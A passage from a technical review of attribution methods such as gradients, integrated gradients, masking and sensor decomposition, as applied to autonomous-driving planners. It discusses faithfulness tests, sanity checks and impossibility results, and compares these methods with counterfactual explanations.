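Here *x* is the input, *xᵢ* is one of its values, such as the red channel of one pixel, and *F*(*x*) is the model's output as a single number. The gradient is the rate at which *F* changes when *xᵢ* increases slightly and the other values stay fixed. Calculating it takes one run of the model and one backward pass through the network, which requires access to the network's weights.

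The gradient can miss an obvious cause because it reflects only the effect of slight changes. Suppose a model's braking output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a red light rises from 0 to 0.4, and stays at 1 for any brighter light. At a brightness of 0.8, a slight change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero even if the light is the only reason for braking.

Integrated gradients correct this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input *b*, often a black image, to the real input:

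*sᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

In the example, the gradient is 2.5 over the first half of the path and zero over the second half, so its average is 1.25. Multiplying this by the brightness of 0.8 gives 1, the whole braking output. In general, the scores of all the values add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*). A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at perhaps 50 points on the path, which takes about 50 times as much work as calculating it once. The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel always scores zero, even if the car braked for a dark shadow.

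Masking hides part of the input and reruns the model:

*sᵢ* = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*₋ᵢ)

Here *x*₋ᵢ is the input with part *i* replaced by a filler, such as grey or black. Hiding the red light in the example gives it a score of 1. Masking needs no access to the weights, but every mask requires another run of the model. Masking each pixel of the example image separately would take 131,072 runs, so researchers usually mask larger regions. RISE, a widely used method from 2018, hides many random combinations of regions and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that left it visible.

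| Method | What it needs | Work per map | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the network's weights | one run and one backward pass | effect of a slight change |
| Integrated gradients | the weights and a baseline | often 50 or more of each | share of the difference from the baseline |
| Masking | a model that can be rerun, and a filler | one run per mask, often thousands | effect of hiding a part |

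### Reducing a path to one number

All three formulas require *F* to be a single number. *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot with two outputs, forward speed and turning speed, and explains only the forward speed. A planner that returns six two-coordinate future positions has twelve outputs, so an engineer has to choose one or combine them into a single number.

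The choice of *F* affects which objects stand out. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian while steering around a parked van. The map should highlight mainly the pedestrian if *F* is the distance the car plans to travel forward, and mainly the van if *F* is how far the path moves to the left. Both maps can be correct, but someone who sees only one may conclude that the other object had no effect.

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines all the coordinates by measuring the distance between the path for an altered image and the original path. This distance covers both the pedestrian and the van but, like the deviations in Counter-nuScenes, doesn't record direction. It also doesn't work with the plain gradient, because it has its minimum, zero, at the unaltered image. The gradient of its square is therefore zero for every pixel, and the map would be blank. Masking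 avoids this problem because it makes large changes to the image.

### Deletion and insertion tests

An attribution map is faithful if its high-scoring regions are the ones the model's output depends on. A deletion test hides the regions one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and reruns the model each time. If the map is faithful, the output should change early. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions in the same order, so the original output should return early if the map is faithful.

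Researchers usually plot the output's similarity to the original at each step and report the area under the curve. Suppose an image has four regions, and hiding them in order of their scores lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area is 0.275. If the reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the area is 0.725. A low area is better for deletion, and a high area is better for insertion.

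Neither test needs a person to judge which regions should matter. But the output may change because of the filler itself rather than because it hides what was there, as with the grey rectangle over a pedestrian.

### Attribution across six cameras

Yang and colleagues applied masking to three openly available end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, each of which receives images from the six nuScenes cameras. They divide each image into small regions of similar neighbouring pixels and pool the regions from all six cameras. They then score a set of regions *S* by

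*F*(*S*) = −*λ*₁‖*ŷ*(*S*) − *ŷ*‖ + *λ*₂‖*ŷ*(*V*∖*S*) − *ŷ*‖

Here *ŷ* is the original path, *ŷ*(*S*) is the path when only the regions in *S* are visible, and *ŷ*(*V*∖*S*) is the path when only those regions are hidden. The first term raises *F* when the regions in *S* are sufficient to reproduce the path, and the second raises it when they are necessary. At each step, the search adds the region that raises *F* the most, and that region's attribution score is the increase in *F*.

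Scoring sets helps at the crossing with a red light and a pedestrian, where hiding one at a time can give both a score of zero. Suppose either is enough to stop the car, and hiding both moves the path by 10 metres. With both weights set to 1, *F* is −10 for the empty set, 0 for the pedestrian alone and 10 for the pedestrian and the light together, so each adds 10. However, the scores would be the same if the car stopped only when both were present, so a reader can't tell from the map which case applies.

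Trying every remaining region at every step is slow, so Yang and colleagues first rank groups of neighbouring regions, then the regions within each group. With 60 regions, a full search takes 1,830 trials (60 in the first step, 59 in the second and so on). With ten groups of six, ranking the groups takes 55 trials and ranking the regions inside them takes 210. Each trial needs two runs of the planner, one for each term of the formula.

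They compared their method with RISE and with EAGLE, a slower search without the grouping step, on 1,000 randomly chosen nuScenes samples.

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
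| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

The grouped search takes between a fifth and a quarter of EAGLE's time and comes fairly close to its results, except on UniAD's insertion test, where it is nearer to RISE. It scores better than RISE partly because it searches for regions that preserve the path when visible and change it when hidden, which is almost exactly what the insertion and deletion tests measure.

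Even the faster search takes 1,270 seconds per sample, which is far too slow to run in a moving car. Mapping UniAD's decisions for all 6,019 nuScenes validation samples one after another would take about 88 days.

### Whether the pattern predicts a bad plan

Yang and colleagues also asked whether a planner is more likely to make a mistake when it relies on a small part of what it sees. They summarise each map with three statistics:

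- The entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each pixel's share of the total attribution across all six images. It is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution.
- The spatial variance, which measures how widely the attribution spreads within each image.
- The Gini coefficient, Σ|*m*_c − *m*_c′| / (2*C* Σ*m*_c), which compares the total attribution *m* of every pair among the *C* cameras. With six cameras, it is 0 if they all have equal totals and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

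They used the statistics to predict two kinds of risk, path error and collisions. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. A collision means the planned path would make the car overlap an annotated object. They report the rank correlation between predicted and actual path error. For collisions, they report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sample with a collision gets a higher predicted risk than one without (0.5 for guessing).

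Crowded or fast-moving scenes might produce both unusual maps and bad plans, so the researchers also made predictions from ten facts about the scene, such as the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles.

| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error (rank correlation): attribution | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Path error: ten scene facts | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
| Path error: both | 0.332 | 0.478 | 0.309 |
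| Collision (AUROC): attribution | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Collision: ten scene facts | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Collision: both | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

The attribution results held up when Yang and colleagues fitted the predictions on 80% of the scenes and tested them on the rest, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.78. They also flagged the tenth of the new samples with the highest predicted error. These included 40% to 42% of the samples with the worst actual errors, about four times as many as expected by chance, but about 60% of the flagged samples were not among the worst.

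The signal also appeared with maps from a different attribution method, RISE, which gave an AUROC of 0.642 for BridgeAD, 0.651 for UniAD and 0.728 for GenAD. For GenAD, however, the most predictive statistic changed from spatial variance to the Gini coefficient, so the evidence for any particular pattern is weaker than the evidence that some pattern exists.

The car's current speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with UniAD's path error, higher than the 0.299 for all three attribution statistics. Yang and colleagues connect this to earlier criticism that planners can do well on nuScenes by extending the car's existing motion. Adding attribution to the scene facts still raised the correlation from 0.405 to 0.478.

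The comparison may understate how much simple facts can predict. For GenAD, speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.648 for collisions, but the ten facts together gave 0.477, which is worse than guessing. A predictor fitted to all ten on the same data should rarely do so much worse than one of them.

Because Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of statistics where necessary to make higher values always mean higher risk, the published figures don't show whether concentrated maps are riskier. The results show that the maps contain a moderate warning signal, but they give less support to the idea that relying on a small area causes mistakes. The researchers warn against treating the scores as proof of safety.

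### Integrated gradients across seven cameras

*TuringPAI* (XPeng Foundation Model Team, 2026) describes a newer example, a driving model that the carmaker XPeng plans to install in its vehicles. The model receives four successive frames from each of seven cameras and plans 72 positions over the next six seconds. To make it fast enough for the car's computer, the team compresses the visual information before passing it to the language model inside the planner. They used integrated gradients to check whether the model relied on the same things with compression as without it.

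In a daytime left turn, the maps for both versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, they highlighted the traffic signal and the rear wheel or tail lights of the vehicle in front. The compressed version's maps tended to concentrate more around such objects, with less attribution on the sky, buildings and vegetation. In one view, its map also highlighted a road user at the front left who was less visible in the other version's map. The team suggests this may be an additional cue for the planned path.

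*TuringPAI* presents this analysis as qualitative. It shows two scenes in detail and five more in an appendix, and reports no insertion or deletion tests. It doesn't specify the baseline image or how the team reduced the 72 positions to a single number, so another researcher couldn't reproduce the maps exactly. The maps cover only the last of the four frames, but some of the evidence that a pedestrian is moving may be in the earlier ones.

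The two versions' average path errors differed by no more than 1.2%, which is consistent with their similar maps. But similar maps don't prove that both versions respond to a cyclist in the same way. One might slow down while the other steers around the cyclist.

### Attribution to lidar points

An attribution method can score a lidar point by the effect of moving it slightly, using gradients, or of deleting it, using masking. A third option is to score the features that the network calculates for each point, as Kuriyal and Kumar (2024) do in *Towards Explainable LiDAR Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation via Gradient Based Target Localization*. Their method, pGS-CAM, adapts the older image technique Grad-CAM to networks that label every lidar point with a class such as "car", "road" or "person".

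These networks produce a separate score for every point and class, so the user first chooses a class and a set of points. pGS-CAM adds up the chosen points' scores for that class to get a single number, *L*. It then calculates

*G*ᵏ = Σⱼ ∂*L* / ∂*A*ⱼᵏ

*H*ⱼ = max(0, Σₖ *G*ᵏ *A*ⱼᵏ)

Here *A*ⱼᵏ is the value of feature *k* at point *j* in one layer of the network. *G*ᵏ measures how strongly that feature affects *L*, and *H*ⱼ is the point's score before it is rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Deeper layers often contain fewer points, so the method gives each original point the score of its nearest remaining neighbour.

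The attribution map depends on which set of points is being explained, just as the map for a path depends on whether forward or sideways distance is chosen. Kuriyal and Kumar show different maps for a single road point, for some of the points on people, and for all the points on cars.

In tests of two networks on street and aerial scans, the first layer of RandLA-Net responded mainly to edges. When the chosen class was "car", the attribution maps for the next few layers highlighted road and terrain points, and the maps began to concentrate on the cars themselves in the fifth layer. In the other network, KPConv, they began to do so in the third layer.

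Kuriyal and Kumar tested faithfulness by removing points and measuring how well the predicted car points still overlapped the true ones. Removing high-scoring points reduced this overlap by an average of 1.36, compared with 0.15 for low-scoring points. These are presumably percentage points, since overlap can't exceed 1. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and in some cases the network still recognised a car with 5,000 points removed.

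Kuriyal and Kumar also reverse the sign of *G*ᵏ to find points that count against a class. They call the resulting attribution maps "counterfactual" explanations, although the method does not produce an altered scan. For "car", the map highlighted fence points, which suggests that the network might recognise the car better without the fence.

### Attribution to beams, shown to users

De Heuvel and colleagues wanted people without technical training to see which obstacles influence a robot. In their virtual-reality simulation, the robot's lidar sends 360 beams, and the software keeps only the shortest distance in each of 15 sectors. A small neural network receives these 15 distances and the position of the goal. The researchers calculate the gradient of the robot's forward speed with respect to each distance. A positive gradient means the robot would go faster if the obstacle in that sector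 were slightly farther away.

They then discard the sign and rescale the 15 scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each object receives the highest score of any beam that hits it, and the display outlines the object in white, with a thicker line for a higher score. The outlines make the scores easy to see, but without the sign, an object looks the same whether moving it away would speed the robot up or slow it down. The rescaling also gives some sector a score of 1 even when all the gradients are tiny, so an object can look important when nothing in the scene has much influence.

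In the study, 24 people watched the robot drive for three seconds, then ranked five objects by their importance to it. Each person did this for 48 scenes, with the outlines visible in half of them and the lidar beams visible in half.

| | Without outlines | With outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the attribution ranking (Kendall's *τ*) | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Pairs of objects in the right order, out of ten | about 7.1 | about 7.6 |

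The improvement was statistically significant, but the "correct" ranking came from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines. The test therefore shows that people could read some of the information in the display, but not that the scores were faithful or that people could predict what the robot would do next. Participants also did fairly well without the outlines, probably by choosing objects that were close to the robot or in its path.

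People also felt they understood the robot better with the displays. On a seven-point scale for how well they could perceive, understand and predict its behaviour, the average was 4.6 with neither display, 5.5 with either one and 5.6 with both, so showing the beams alone helped about as much as showing the attribution scores. Neither display significantly changed people's ratings of their trust in the robot.

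### Splitting a prediction between sensors

When a car brakes for debris that isn't there, an engineer may first want to know whether the mistake came from the camera or the lidar. Switching off one sensor and rerunning the model gives only a rough answer, because the network may process the remaining sensor's data differently when the other is off.

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the original prediction into a part from each sensor and a remainder called the bias. The method runs the network twice. In the first run, with all sensors on, it records the ratio of output to input for every activation unit and the values the network uses to rescale its features. The ratio is 1 or 0 for the most common type of unit, which outputs zero for any negative input.

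In the second run, the method keeps these ratios and values fixed. The network then only multiplies and adds, so the method can send each sensor's contribution through separately. The parts add up to the original prediction:

prediction = camera part + lidar part + bias part

For example, suppose the camera adds 3 to a unit's input, the lidar subtracts 1 and the bias subtracts 0.5. The total is 1.5, so the unit is active, its ratio is 1 and all three contributions pass through unchanged. Now suppose a cyclist pictured on a van adds 3 through the camera, and the van's flat surface subtracts 4 through the lidar. The total is negative, so the ratio is 0 and both contributions become 0. The split at this unit therefore does not show that the lidar prevented a mistake.

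Park and colleagues applied the method to SimpleBEV, a network that marks vehicle locations on a map seen from above but doesn't plan a path. They tested versions that combine cameras with radar, lidar or both. In one radar and camera example, the radar part clearly marked a vehicle that the camera part was uncertain about.

To test the separation, they replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated moment and measured how strongly each part still correlated with its original version.

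| Sensors | Data replaced | Correlation for the replaced sensor | Correlation for the other sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Radar and camera | camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Lidar and camera | lidar | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Lidar and camera | camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The correlations of 1.00 confirm that the calculation keeps the sensors separate, but they follow from its design. The fixed ratios come from the original data, so replacing the radar data can't affect the camera result. Without the fixed ratios and values, replacing the radar data lowered the camera result's correlation to 0.76. The 0.44 in the last row may also reflect the fixed ratios, which still contain information about the original scene after the camera images change. A stronger test of faithfulness would use the split to predict which detections disappear when a sensor fails, then switch off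 that sensor in the unmodified network.

The method requires much less computation than masking image regions. Park and colleagues processed 6,019 samples in about three hours on four graphics cards. They also compared its computation with that of Shapley values, which average a sensor's effect over every combination of the other sensors. Shapley values require 2ᴹ runs for *M* sensors, but this is only eight runs for camera, radar and lidar, so the reduction in computation is modest.

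Some of the prediction is not assigned to any sensor. The bias part includes interactions between the sensors, so it can itself show where vehicles are. The problem is greater in networks that use attention, which multiplies features together to decide which information to combine. If one feature comes from the camera and the other from the radar, their product belongs to neither sensor alone. Park and colleagues applied their method to one such network, but could extract only the main part for each sensor and left the shared terms for future work.

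## Can attribution replace counterfactuals?

Attribution can largely replace counterfactuals when an engineer wants to know which part of the input mattered. It is less useful for finding out what about that part mattered, or what would have changed the decision.

### The case for attribution

Most counterfactual methods for images need a generator that can produce an altered street scene. An engineer can compute attribution scores with only the driving model and the recording, without defining a "different decision" in advance. The scores describe the frame the car recorded rather than a generator's reconstruction of it, and they cover unusual objects, such as a mattress on a motorway, in the same way as common ones.

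Gradients can also be computed for nearly every numerical input, including lidar distances and the car's past positions. Integrated gradients give every score in the units of the output, so scores can be compared across sensors. If the output is the distance the car plans to travel, each score is in metres, whether it is for a camera region, a lidar beam or the record of past motion. This would help with planners like the one Gagvani and colleagues studied, whose features depended more on the route instruction and past motion than on the image. Some networks sort lidar points into grid cells, and gradients can't pass through the choice of cell, but masking works on those networks too.

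### Where, but not what

Suppose a car has stopped at a crossing, and the saliency map highlights the traffic light. The model may have responded to the red lamp, to the light's position above the lane or to the presence of a signal. The map does not show which, because all three involve the same pixels. A highlighted pedestrian is just as ambiguous, since the model may have responded to her presence, her distance from the kerb or the direction she is facing.

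*GANterfactual*, which presents a counterfactual method for chest X-rays, argues that saliency maps in general show users which areas are relevant but leave them to work out why. In an X-ray, the cloudiness that suggests pneumonia appears in the same places where a healthy lung looks clear, so a map may highlight the lungs for either diagnosis. Similarly, a map could highlight the traffic light whether the car stops at red or drives on at green.

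A map of important locations can't separate colour from shape when both occupy the same pixels. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset designed with this problem in mind. Its images show abstract animals made of eight blocks, and the classifier used in the study relies partly on the blocks' colour and partly on their shape.

Attribution scores sometimes contain more information than the map displays. If less red and more green would both reduce braking, the signed gradients for a pixel's three colour values point to colour as the cause. A display that combines the three values or drops the signs omits this information.

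Gradients can also estimate the effect of a particular edit. The engineer multiplies the gradient for each pixel by the change in that pixel's value and adds up the results. But this requires the edited image, so an engineer who wants to know the effect of turning a pedestrian around must first create an image of her facing the other way. The estimate is also only reliable for small changes.

### Same scores, opposite counterfactuals

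A small example shows that attribution scores may not determine the counterfactual, even when they are exactly right. Let *a* and *b* be two reasons to stop, such as a red light and a pedestrian, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. Two models calculate a stopping score from them, and the car stops if the score is 0.75 or higher:

*f* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

*g* = (*a* + *b*) / 2

At the crossing, both reasons are present, so both models give a score of 1. Integrated gradients start from a baseline where *a* and *b* are 0 and follow the straight path on which both equal *α*. On this path, the gradient of *f* with respect to *a* is 1 − *b* = 1 − *α*, which averages 1/2 as *α* goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of *g* with respect to *a* is 1/2 everywhere. Since *a* and *b* play the same role, each reason gets an attribution of 1/2 in both models.

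| | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both reasons present | 1 (stop) | 1 (stop) |
| Integrated gradients, for each reason | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Plain gradient, for each reason | 0 | 1/2 |
| Score after removing one reason | 1 (stop) | 0.5 (go) |
| Score after removing both | 0 (go) | 0 (go) |

"Without the pedestrian, the car would have driven on" is therefore true of *g* but false of *f*, although their integrated gradients are identical. The plain gradient differs between the two models, but for *f* it is zero with respect to both reasons. An estimate based on that gradient would show no change in *f*'s score when both reasons are removed, but the score actually falls from 1 to 0.

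The region search of Yang and colleagues has the same difficulty. With equal weights, its combined score gives each reason a value of 1 in both models, although the two terms that make up the score differ between the models. In *f*, either reason alone reproduces the full score and hiding one changes nothing, whereas in *g*, either reason alone gives half the full score and hiding one lowers the score by half.

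Richer forms of attribution can close this gap. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the change from an original input to a counterfactual among the features, and separates the effects of single features from their interactions. In *f*, each reason has an effect of 1 on its own and their interaction is −1. In *g*, the effects are 1/2 each and the interaction is zero. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) replaces the single saliency map with a graph of how different combinations of visible regions affect a classifier's confidence. The graph would show that either the light or the pedestrian is enough for *f*. These methods require more calculation and give people more to read, since 60 regions form 1,770 pairs.

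### Masking is a counterfactual with a crude edit

Masking tests the model on an altered input, so each score measures the effect of a counterfactual change. Atakishiyev and colleagues class masking methods as saliency techniques, yet they describe counterfactual explanations in almost the same terms, as changing the input slightly and observing the effect. In practice, the two differ in the quality of the edit. When a mask covers a red traffic light, for example, the filler that replaces the light determines which counterfactual is tested.

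| Filler over the red light | Would the car still have stopped if… |
|---|---|
| black | the signal had been unlit? |
| a blurred copy of the region | the signal had been red but out of focus? |
| the average colour of the image | a plain patch had covered the signal? |
| the sky and buildings behind it | there had been no signal? |
| the same signal showing green | the signal had been green? |

A model could reasonably stop for an unlit signal and drive on where there is no signal. The light could therefore correctly get a score near zero if the filler is an unlit signal and a high score if the filler shows no signal.

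With lidar, an engineer can similarly delete a van's points, set the beams that hit it to the sensor's maximum range, or fill in the wall behind it. The baseline in integrated gradients is also a kind of filler, but for the whole input rather than one object.

The last two fillers in the table are the most useful, but both require generating a plausible piece of street. Masking therefore avoids the need for a generator only when a crude edit is good enough. Deletion tests don't solve this problem, because they also need a filler. If the deletion test uses the same filler as the search for important regions, a good result shows only that the attribution map is faithful for that filler.

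### Whether the maps depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps reflect anything the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that barely changes in either test can't explain what the trained network learned.

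The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, the technique that Kuriyal and Kumar adapted to lidar. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and when combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in an image without using a trained model.

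When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, a bird's outline remained visible in the integrated gradients map. The formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the map still contains shapes from the image. But when they included the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

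This weakens the evidence from XPeng's driving model, whose developers compared such maps by eye. Two maps can look alike partly because they show the same street, so comparing the signed scores would have been more convincing.

Later tests show that the result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as patches. Integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps, where 1 means the same pattern. The model's built-in map scored 0.963, but its old and new versions shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance. Maps from RISE, the masking method that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, also had a cosine similarity near 1, although the ranking of their patches changed more.

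*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images. The table gives the rank correlation with the original map for Grad-CAM and for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| final classification layer only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
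| and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Randomising the final layers, which turn detected features into a diagnosis, barely changed SmoothGrad's maps. *FedXCrop* treats this as a partial failure, but some of the similarity may be legitimate because the earlier layers were still trained and detected the same edges and spots. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites published criticism of randomising from the top down and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

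The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. The plain gradient passes, yet it gives zero for both reasons in *f*. None of the tested networks plans a path, but an engineer could run the weight test on a driving model without retraining it.

### What the scores can't determine

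Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about inferring a model's behaviour from attribution scores in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the query and its output for the baseline. It is *linear* if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

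A model with a single input is enough to see the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the query is 1, and compare two models:

*A*(*x*) = *x*

*B*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*²

*A* and *B* both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the query, so completeness forces the score to be 1 in both cases. But near the query, *A* rises as *x* increases, while *B* falls. If *x* is the brightness of a lamp and the output is braking, the score can't tell us whether dimming the lamp slightly would weaken the braking, as in *A*, or strengthen it, as in *B*.

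Bilodeau and colleagues show that this also happens with many inputs, provided that the possible models include functions that bend enough between the baseline and the query. Neural networks easily meet this condition. In the worst case, no rule based on the scores does better than random guessing at deciding whether increasing an input would raise the output, or whether the model ignores that input.

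The theorem describes a worst case, and real networks may behave more regularly than *B*. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found near-random results in experiments on image data, so the problem isn't confined to contrived functions. The scores do still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete, and it gives the right direction for very small changes to the input. The baseline matters too. Moving it from 0 to 0.9 in the example makes the score 0.1 for *A* and −0.08 for *B*, which correctly shows that they respond in opposite directions to slight dimming. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question, which for a driving model means counterfactual scenes.

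Counterfactuals have a similar limit. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that, if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual by itself gives no information about the model's decisions on other inputs. It becomes informative only with a stability guarantee, such as that inputs close to the query get the same decision. A true nearest counterfactual provides such a guarantee because no closer input gets the desired output, but the best scene that a search happens to find does not.

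*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with models that engineers retrain. Suppose a red light and a stopped car ahead nearly always occur together in the training data. One trained model may rely more on the light, and another that drives equally well may rely more on the car. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can be stable only if it leaves the two features unranked. An accurate ranking is still possible for the one model that was driving, but it may not hold after the next update.

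### Studies that gave people both

User studies of image counterfactuals are rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers that include one. The clearest comparison with saliency maps comes from *GANterfactual*, which randomly assigned 118 people, nearly all without healthcare experience, to three groups. The X-rays and the pneumonia classifier were the same for all three, but one group saw counterfactual images, one saw saliency maps from LRP, which traces the output back through the network, and one saw saliency maps from LIME, which approximates the classifier near the image with a simpler model.

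The participants predicted the classifier's diagnosis for 12 images and then described the features they thought it used. The table shows the counterfactual group's lead in standard deviations.

| Measure | Lead over LRP | Lead over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the diagnosis | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
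| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |

The large lead in prediction is less impressive than it looks, because people could see the explanation while they predicted the diagnosis for the same image. If the counterfactual was cloudier than the original, a participant could infer that the classifier had called the original healthy. The saliency maps gave no such clue, because the researchers had left out the negative scores after these confused people in a pilot study. In the descriptions, which are better evidence, people in the saliency groups often named organs or regions, such as the spine or abdomen, when the classifier was responding to cloudiness.

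The method in *GANterfactual* also makes strong, obvious changes. The paper suggests that the method works best when the decision depends on texture, but makes no general claim about decisions that depend on whether an object is present or where it is, as many driving decisions do.

Two radiologists gained much less in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023). They saw 240 classifier predictions, half of them false alarms, once with three saliency maps and once with a short video that gradually removed the features behind the prediction. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. Ideally, an explanation raises confidence in correct predictions and lowers it in false alarms.

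The counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on average (*p* = 0.01) and in false alarms by 0.04, which was not significant. So they didn't help the radiologists detect mistakes overall. For masses, however, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false alarms. In these false alarms, the video could show an implanted port shrinking, revealing that the classifier had mistaken it for a mass. An engineer investigating braking for debris that wasn't there needs this kind of help. The comparison was slightly unfair to attribution, because one of the three maps used guided backpropagation, which had failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. The counterfactual display also included a heatmap of the changes.

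In *CX-ToM* (2021), people who saw counterfactuals stated as named concepts scored significantly higher on "justified trust", a measure of how well they understood what the model would do, than people who saw LIME, LRP or SHAP. Experts scored 51.1% with LRP and 42.1% with LIME, while non-experts scored 31.1% with LRP and 46.1% with LIME. According to one counterfactual, the model would have labelled a deerhound a greyhound if the dog had a black-and-white pattern and no woolliness. Because the counterfactuals included concept names, it is unclear how much of their advantage came from the names alone.

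Other studies compare each kind of explanation with none. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps helped people notice some features a network responds to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. Sixt and colleagues showed counterfactuals to some of their 240 participants and, as a control that the OCTET study lacked, showed others the same number of ordinary images sorted by the model's output. Both groups were about equally good at identifying what the model relied on, although counterfactuals made some features easier to identify.

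Overall, people seem to learn more about what a model responds to from counterfactuals than from saliency maps, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. None of these comparisons used driving scenes or planned paths.

### Using attribution to choose the edits

The two kinds of explanation work better together, because an engineer can use attribution to find possible causes and edits to test them. Suppose a car brakes on an empty road, and the attribution map highlights a dark patch of tar, a shadow and a few lidar points from spray. The engineer can repaint the tar to match the road, remove the shadow and delete the spray points, one at a time, and rerun the model after each edit.

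If no single edit changes the decision, the model may be behaving like *f*, so the engineer should also try editing pairs. Ten shortlisted candidates need 10 single edits and 45 paired edits, or 55 in total. Testing all 60 regions of an image this way would take 1,830. The plain gradient is a poor way to make the shortlist because it can assign zero to two reasons that are each sufficient for the decision. Integrated gradients or a search over sets of regions would keep both.

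Some edits should change regions with low scores. If repainting a random piece of wall moves the path as much as repainting the tar, the effect probably comes from the editing itself. For a planner that starts from random noise, the engineer also has to repeat each edit with several seeds, because the object ranks were so unstable in Counter-nuScenes.

Counterfactual edits can be unhelpful if the shortlist of objects to edit is poor. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021), people tried to predict whether a model that answers questions about pictures would be right about a new picture. Seeing edited pictures helped when the objects to remove were chosen using human attention. When they were chosen using the model's own attention values, the edits were not significantly better than no examples or random ones. Attention values differ from attribution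 scores, and Yang and colleagues warn that attention values may not reflect the evidence a planner uses.

Some researchers use a classifier both to choose where to edit an image and to make the edit. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) turns "healthy" scans into "diseased" ones using the classifier instead of a separate generator, but leaves to future work the question of whether clinicians benefit.

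Attribution can also show how much each change in a counterfactual contributed to its effect. One STEEX counterfactual, for example, changed both a traffic light and another car's brake lights. A method like *Aumann-SHAP* could divide the effect between the two changes and their interaction, but with only two changes, it is simpler to undo each one and run the model again.
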